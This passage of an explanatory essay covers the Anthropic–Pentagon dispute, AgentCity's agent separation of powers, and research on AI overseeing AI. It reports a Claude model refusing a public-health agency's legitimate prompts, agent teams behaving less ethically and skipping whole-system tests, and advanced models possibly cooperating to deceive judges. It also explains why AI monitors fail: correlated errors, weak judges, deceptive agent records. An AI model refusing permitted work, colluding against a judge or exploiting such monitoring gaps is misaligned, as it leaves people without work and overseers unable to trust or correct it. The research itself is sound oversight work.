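The two courts applied different laws, but they also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do. Lin reasoned that Claude was no riskier than any competitor's model, so only the company's criticism could explain the penalty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that an unpredictable product from a vendor the department does not trust was reason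 enough for the label. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier that falls out with the Pentagon could qualify as a risk.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises that worry for contractors generally. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

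The full court had not ruled on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If both existing decisions stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems but cannot cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from contractors' unrelated work.

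### What the supplier could prevent

Anthropic's interests conflicted with the Pentagon's on two uses of its product, but the two agreed on nearly everything else. The company kept offering help, including early access to its new Mythos model for cybersecurity. Anthropic was also far weaker than the government it was resisting.

| What the government might do | Could Anthropic stop it? |
|---|---|
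| Use a Claude model it already has for a banned purpose | Not directly. The ban was only a term in a contract, and the company could not see a breach |
| Get a future Claude model built for that purpose | Yes, by refusing to train it, unless the government used the Defense Production Act |
| Use another company's model instead | No |
| Exclude Claude from Pentagon systems | Not so far |
| Bar Claude from the whole government and punish contractors | It won on this in the California court |

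The third row limits all the others. An order that needs 500 officials fails if one of them spoils it, but a government that needs one supplier succeeds if any of them agrees. If five companies could do the job and each independently had a 60 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 8 percent of the time. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Refusal by suppliers can work when one company is well ahead of the rest or when they all refuse together, but the first case is the concentration of capability that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

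The cost of refusing was also high. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in canceled contracts. Lin found that the government meant to make a public example of the company, and other suppliers have presumably noticed. The chance of preventing the two uses was small and the cost was large, so by the inequality in the first section, Anthropic must have put a high value on refusing. It said that removing the limits would erode its founding purpose. It may also have expected refusing to win support from customers and staff who shared that view.

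Anthropic did make the dispute public. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and Rozenshtein himself supported the company in court. Voters and Congress now know that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits on these two uses, which they might not have learned if Anthropic had quietly agreed.

### The case against a private veto

The government's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress writes the laws that bind the military, while nobody elected Amodei. This argument does not depend on whether Claude has a back door. Trump and Hegseth both put it crudely, but Thayer (2026) makes it more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration. He writes that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but a supplier whose product the military depends on should not keep control over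 lawful uses of it.

The Pentagon had one piece of evidence that such control would be awkward in practice. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company, in real time, for an exception to one of its limits. Having to call a vendor during an attack would be a real problem for a commander. A precedent that protects limits most people like would also protect a supplier that refused to let its software help collect taxes or investigate monopolies.

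One good reply is that a company that declines to sell can block a use only if the buyer has no other supplier, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Another is that the executive usually decides for itself what the law allows in secret military and intelligence work, so "all lawful uses" mostly means whatever uses its own lawyers accept. Its internal legal review has also weakened since 2025.

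Neither reply makes a company a good check on the president. Anthropic, or any new owners, can change its terms at any time, and the public has no say. Congress could settle this by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. It has the legitimacy the company lacks, and it could demand records the company could not see. But the president could veto such a law, so its supporters would probably have to attach it to a defense spending bill that he needs.

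### AI as a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating the most capable AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, because they think arguments between governments and companies leave these systems out. Laws now treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, depending on the country and the subject. None of these categories reflects the fact that some systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what news people see, with little human involvement. The proposal does not depend on AI being a legal person or conscious, and the law already treats companies as actors without assuming that they have feelings.

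The framework covers how AI moves five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) among the four actors. Its three authors propose checks and balances among all four, spread over many institutions, but only for liberal democracies with market economies.

This helps identify power that a company or agency has handed to an AI system without deciding to, but it is incomplete as a plan for checks. Madison wanted each department to have a will of its own, and today's AI systems get their behavior from one of the other actors. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which would not answer some of the agency's prompts. These refusals acted as a brake, though on a public health agency with good reason to ask. Anthropic then worked with the agency to remove the obstacle, which shows that the supplier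 controls this kind of brake.

If nobody could change the system, it would have the independence Madison asked for, and the other three would need some way to restrain it. Its power might also keep growing, as Bryan predicted for whichever body became stronger than the others.

A more modest version would build refusals into the AI that governments use. Davidson and his co-authors want models that will not help anyone seize power, and others have proposed "law-following AI". Since copies of a model behave alike, this could be a stronger brake than 500 officials, who can each give in to threats. These safeguards need public rules about what the system will refuse, tests by someone whom neither the company nor the president can dismiss, and a ban on swapping in a model without them. Rozenshtein says researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. *AI and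 the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) proposes a research program on these risks.

### AI for the checkers

Congress can use AI too. The executive has far more staff, and Congress has never been able to match it in reading and analysis. If AI lets fewer people do that work, staff size will matter less, and Congress's use of chatbots is a first step in that direction. AI cannot close the rest of the gap, which comes from the executive's secrecy, force and ability to act first.

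AI might even make the executive easier to inspect. Two officials who agree in person to do something improper leave no record, but software can log every instruction. The version of Claude that the Pentagon used already recorded a risk score for each prompt, though Anthropic could not see the scores. An inspector with a security clearance could learn more from such logs than anyone could usually learn about human staff. But the law would have to require agencies to keep the logs and hand them over, and the inspector would need protection. Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI, although a president can fire one, as Trump has shown.

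Judges would need their own experts to make sense of this evidence, and Rozenshtein suggests that courts appoint them. Faster reading would help courts handle hundreds of challenges to presidential actions. It would not have helped Anthropic much, because its case in Washington took more than six months even on a fast schedule, and most of that time was spent on written arguments, a hearing and the judges' deliberation.

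Citizens could gain more. McCubbins's fire alarms work badly for people who are poor, scattered or unorganized, and a model that can draft a complaint or court petition would help them raise an alarm. They would still have to know that someone has harmed them, and they would need a model that the executive cannot shut off or change by pressuring its maker. Someone with power would also have to care about the complaint. The same tools would let a government bury real complaints under millions of its own messages.

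None of this deals with speed. Rozenshtein would have Congress authorize powerful AI systems before agencies deploy them, and would have emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. Under both rules the executive would have to stop if Congress did nothing, so acting slowly would not put Congress at a disadvantage. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 has a similar default. It failed in 2025 because officials who answered to the president controlled the payments, and the same officials would control the AI.

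## AI agents set to check one another

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools and messages. Nobody can read everything that a large group of them does, so the people who run them often set other agents to check the work. An operator can easily make the checker as strong as the agent it checks by running a second copy of the same model. It is harder to give the two conflicting interests. An agent's interests here are whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue, and two copies of one model have had the same training.

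### An economy of agents with three branches

One proposed solution copies the separation of powers quite literally. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, expect agents that belong to different people and companies to work together on the open internet, where no single person could see how they plan, carry out and evaluate their work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), an earlier paper from the same project, credits the idea to Montesquieu, Locke and the framers of the US Constitution.

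In AgentCity, the laws are smart contracts, programs that run exactly as written on a public blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter).

| Branch | Who holds it | What it can do | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | AI agents | Vote on contracts that set tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | How agents have performed, but not the inner workings of a task under way |
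| Execution | Software, used by agents that win tasks by bidding | Carry out the contracts, but not change them | The terms of a contract, but not the debate behind it |
| Adjudication | Humans | Freeze agents, amend the constitution and confiscate deposits | The record of work and votes |

A proposal needs five sponsors, and at least 60 percent of the agents must vote. Software then rejects any contract that exceeds its budget or breaks the separation of branches. An agent that wins a task must submit a digital fingerprint of its work records before anyone evaluates the result, so that it cannot rewrite them later. Every agent has a human owner who puts down a deposit, which a panel of at least five people can take away.

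The deposit gives owners a motive to keep their own agents honest, but it gives the branches much less reason to resist one another, because the agents that vote on contracts also bid to carry them out. As bidders, they all gain from generous budgets and low quality standards, much like the farm committee in Niskanen's account of legislatures. Humans set the overall limits on funding, which helps, but the design separates the functions of government more than the agents that perform them.

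Ruan and Zhang have not yet tested the full system. They plan to run 200 agents for 200 rounds, ten times under each of four arrangements that range from no rules to all three branches. They will instruct 60 percent of the agents to be cooperative, 25 percent to be self-interested and 15 percent to be hostile. Halfway through, they will add 15 more hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable and declare one finished project a failure. They predict that the full system will complete more than 80 percent of its projects and the one with no rules fewer than 40 percent.

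The only results reported so far are from a five-agent pilot, which showed that the experiment was feasible. Even the full experiment will not test the human branch, because fixed decision rules will stand in for the human panel. The design also assumes that the agents who run the debates and turn decisions into code are trustworthy, and that at least one branch is honest.

### Separate roles, same model

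Ruan and Zhang give a condition for deterring an owner from cheating:

chance of detection × deposit × share confiscated > gain from cheating

Suppose the deposit is 100 and the panel would confiscate all of it. If the system catches half of all cheats, cheating pays only when it brings in more than 50. For valuable tasks, the system detects cheating by having several agents do the same work and comparing their results. Ruan and Zhang warn that this works badly if the agents run on the same model, since they will tend to make the same mistakes. If the system catches only one cheat in ten, cheating pays whenever it brings in more than 10.

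Using different models helps less than one might hope. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Their measure builds on a simpler one:

similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a worker and its checker each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they match on 91 percent instead, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The checker then misses 55 percent of the questions the worker misses, instead of 10 percent. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for each model's confidence.

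In one study, nine models judged the answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 hard exam questions, without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another, but 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model 41 percent.

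Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. They could not fully explain why, and they studied only multiple-choice questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models share more errors when they are accurate, and when they have the same developer or underlying design. That suggests choosing a checker from a rival company. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges comparing pairs of answers, reports that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28 percent of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better when each judge's vote was counted as independent evidence, but not when the test accounted for the correlation between judges.

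A model that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will miss faults it cannot recognize, however hard it tries to find them. There is less evidence on whether models also have the same goals. In simulated societies described by Fortune (2026), agents running on Claude approved 98 percent of the proposals they voted on. Agents running on Gemini or Grok agreed about 55 to 85 percent of the time, and a society of mixed models disagreed the most. The Gemini society also recorded 683 crimes in 15 days, so disagreement alone did not produce good government.

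Instructions can put AI systems in conflict even when their training does not. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about scientific developments that participants were unlikely to know. About half the participants started with a false general belief, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. Their accuracy did not improve when a single copy argued for one answer.

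So two copies of a model can usefully oppose each other when someone assigns them opposite sides. The effect was modest, since guessing would have been right half the time. An agent in a real organization also has to notice problems on its own, while a debater only has to argue.

### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied that problem in teams with no conflicting goals. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 12 tasks by some of the same researchers, found that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically, and that well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

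In one of the new experiments, a team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test had sepsis and the budget paid for treating only 14.

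A single agent usually chose to spend more and save more patients. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second experiment, where the agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding false stories, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. A team's behavior is therefore hard to predict from how the same model behaves alone or how a team behaves on another task.

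Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed patients going untreated and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Allowing for these behaviors cut the single agent's average lead in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. This fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. In the news task the same behaviors explained only about a sixth of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

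They then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

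The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Before dividing up the work, the project manager wrote a document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe. Having both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. The document seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious, because having it alone did not make teams test the whole program more often.

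Most ordinary checks failed. Agents reviewed one another's work before it counted as finished, and in some teams the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither kind of review reliably closed the gap. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either, which fits Hamilton's view that a council made it harder to tell who was responsible.

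The Chinese leaders who waited for one another to object to Bo Xilai had careers to lose, whereas these agents risked nothing by speaking up and mostly just kept to their tasks. In both cases, it helps if everybody knows whose job it is to object. In a third experiment, on writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics score of teams running on one model above that of the single agent. This is close to Madison's rule that a department should have a will of its own, though the lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team.

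The results cover only Claude models. They also use the single agent's choice as the standard, and the best sepsis teams caught more cases and spent more money than a single agent would.

### When the overseer is weaker

All of these agents were equally capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the overseer is weaker, using the Elo ratings that rank chess players. If an overseer has a rating of *G* at some game and its opponent has *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

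1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An opponent 400 points ahead therefore wins ten games out of eleven. But a model that leads by 400 points in general ability may lead by more or less at a particular game. So Engels and colleagues had models of different abilities play one another and estimated how quickly each side's skill at the game rose with general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

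One of the four games was Mafia, in which a model secretly played a killer who eliminated one player each night, and five villagers discussed by day whom to vote out. Another was debate, in which a judge had to pick the truthful side without seeing the source material.

| Game | Overseer's chance of success when the opponent is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |

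The figure for debate makes it look more effective than it is, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Debate still has the advantage that more capable debaters did not fool the judge more often, since each faced an equally capable opponent, while more capable judges did better. But this advantage depends on the debaters opposing each other. Engels and colleagues say that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, in which case their equal ability would not help.

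Both figures are projections from fitted curves. They assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps check a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps has an 80 percent chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time.

In an experiment by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answered coding and logic problems, a second copy of it critiqued each answer and was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, compared with hearing only from the model that answered. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles itself, but a critic still improved its score as a judge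 by 14 points.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge tested its objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized its objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument did not help. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a good objection the judge can check matters more than a long debate.

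In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent after debate, but the fall was not statistically significant. When several copies of one model discussed a case as a panel, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

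A very weak judge may do better when AI models cooperate than when they argue against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement together and the judge reviewed the result. The weakest judges did 6.3 percent better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 percent worse, probably because they could learn from the debaters' arguments. The test used only one pair of strong models. A weak judge who relies on the models' agreement can also be misled by any mistake they share.

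### Rost's argument that checks fail together

If oversight gets harder as the gap grows, it might stop working at some point. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always assumed those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens can follow officials' reasons, recognize arbitrary treatment and judge whether a policy worked. Theorists did not need to state this assumption because it had always been true.

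Rost uses central banks as an example. A central bank publishes its reasoning, answers questions from legislators, and has leaders whom politicians can replace. If its published reasoning is unclear, legislators can still question it, and their staff economists can see whether inflation is on target. One check can be weak while the others work. But all three depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that if an AI system far more capable than any human institution held such a role, overseers would lose that ability and all three checks would weaken together.

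Suppose each of three checks catches 70 percent of abuses. If the checks fail independently, about 3 percent of abuses get past all three. If all three miss the same abuses because the overseers cannot understand what happened, 30 percent get through, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Rost judges such a system by six standards and finds that it fails four of them in ways that better technology would not fix. He thinks careful design might fix the system's tendency to expand its role and the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks the other two failures require new political theory, because he doubts that existing theory can explain how people could accept reasons they can't follow, or control a system that far outperforms them.

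Some of this is true by definition, because he calls a gap "radical" when it breaks the arrangements that work for existing institutions. His claim that these arrangements fail together is more substantial, but by his own account it covers only three of the six standards, and he supports it with reasoning and historical cases rather than measurements. In experiments by Engels and colleagues, success declined gradually, at gaps far smaller than the one he has in mind.

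### Checking what one could not produce

Rost's argument is weaker where an answer takes less ability to check than to produce. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to write. If a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a fairly small program can check that every step follows from the ones before. The reader has to understand what the proof claims to prove and trust the checking program, but does not have to follow the argument, so the check is no weaker when the author is far more capable than the reader.

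*FormalJudge* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. A small model extracts simple facts from a record of what an agent did, and a logic program checks them against the rules. The test used 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Ordinary AI judges got worse as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing lies. The logic program's lead over the best of those judges grew with agent size. The small model can still get the facts wrong, but extracting them is much easier than judging a whole record.

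This is good evidence against the idea that all checks must rest on the overseer's ability to understand the system, but it applies only where someone can state exactly what counts as a correct result. AgentCity's software can reject a contract that exceeds its budget, but not one that pays for a pointless task. No program can check whether a war is justified or a tax is fair, and people most want to hold governments to account on those questions. Measuring results is only a partial substitute, because a very capable system might influence the measures people use to judge it, as Rost points out.

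Even an easy check works only if someone carries it out. In the sepsis experiment, any agent could have run the program on the patient records and counted the missed cases. The teams failed partly because their agents often did not do this.

Rost suggests limiting a superintelligent system to areas where people can judge the results, and having several such systems check one another. He concedes that his analysis covers only a single system, and that several with different goals might do better. They would also need different blind spots, but the models that Goel and colleagues studied made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.
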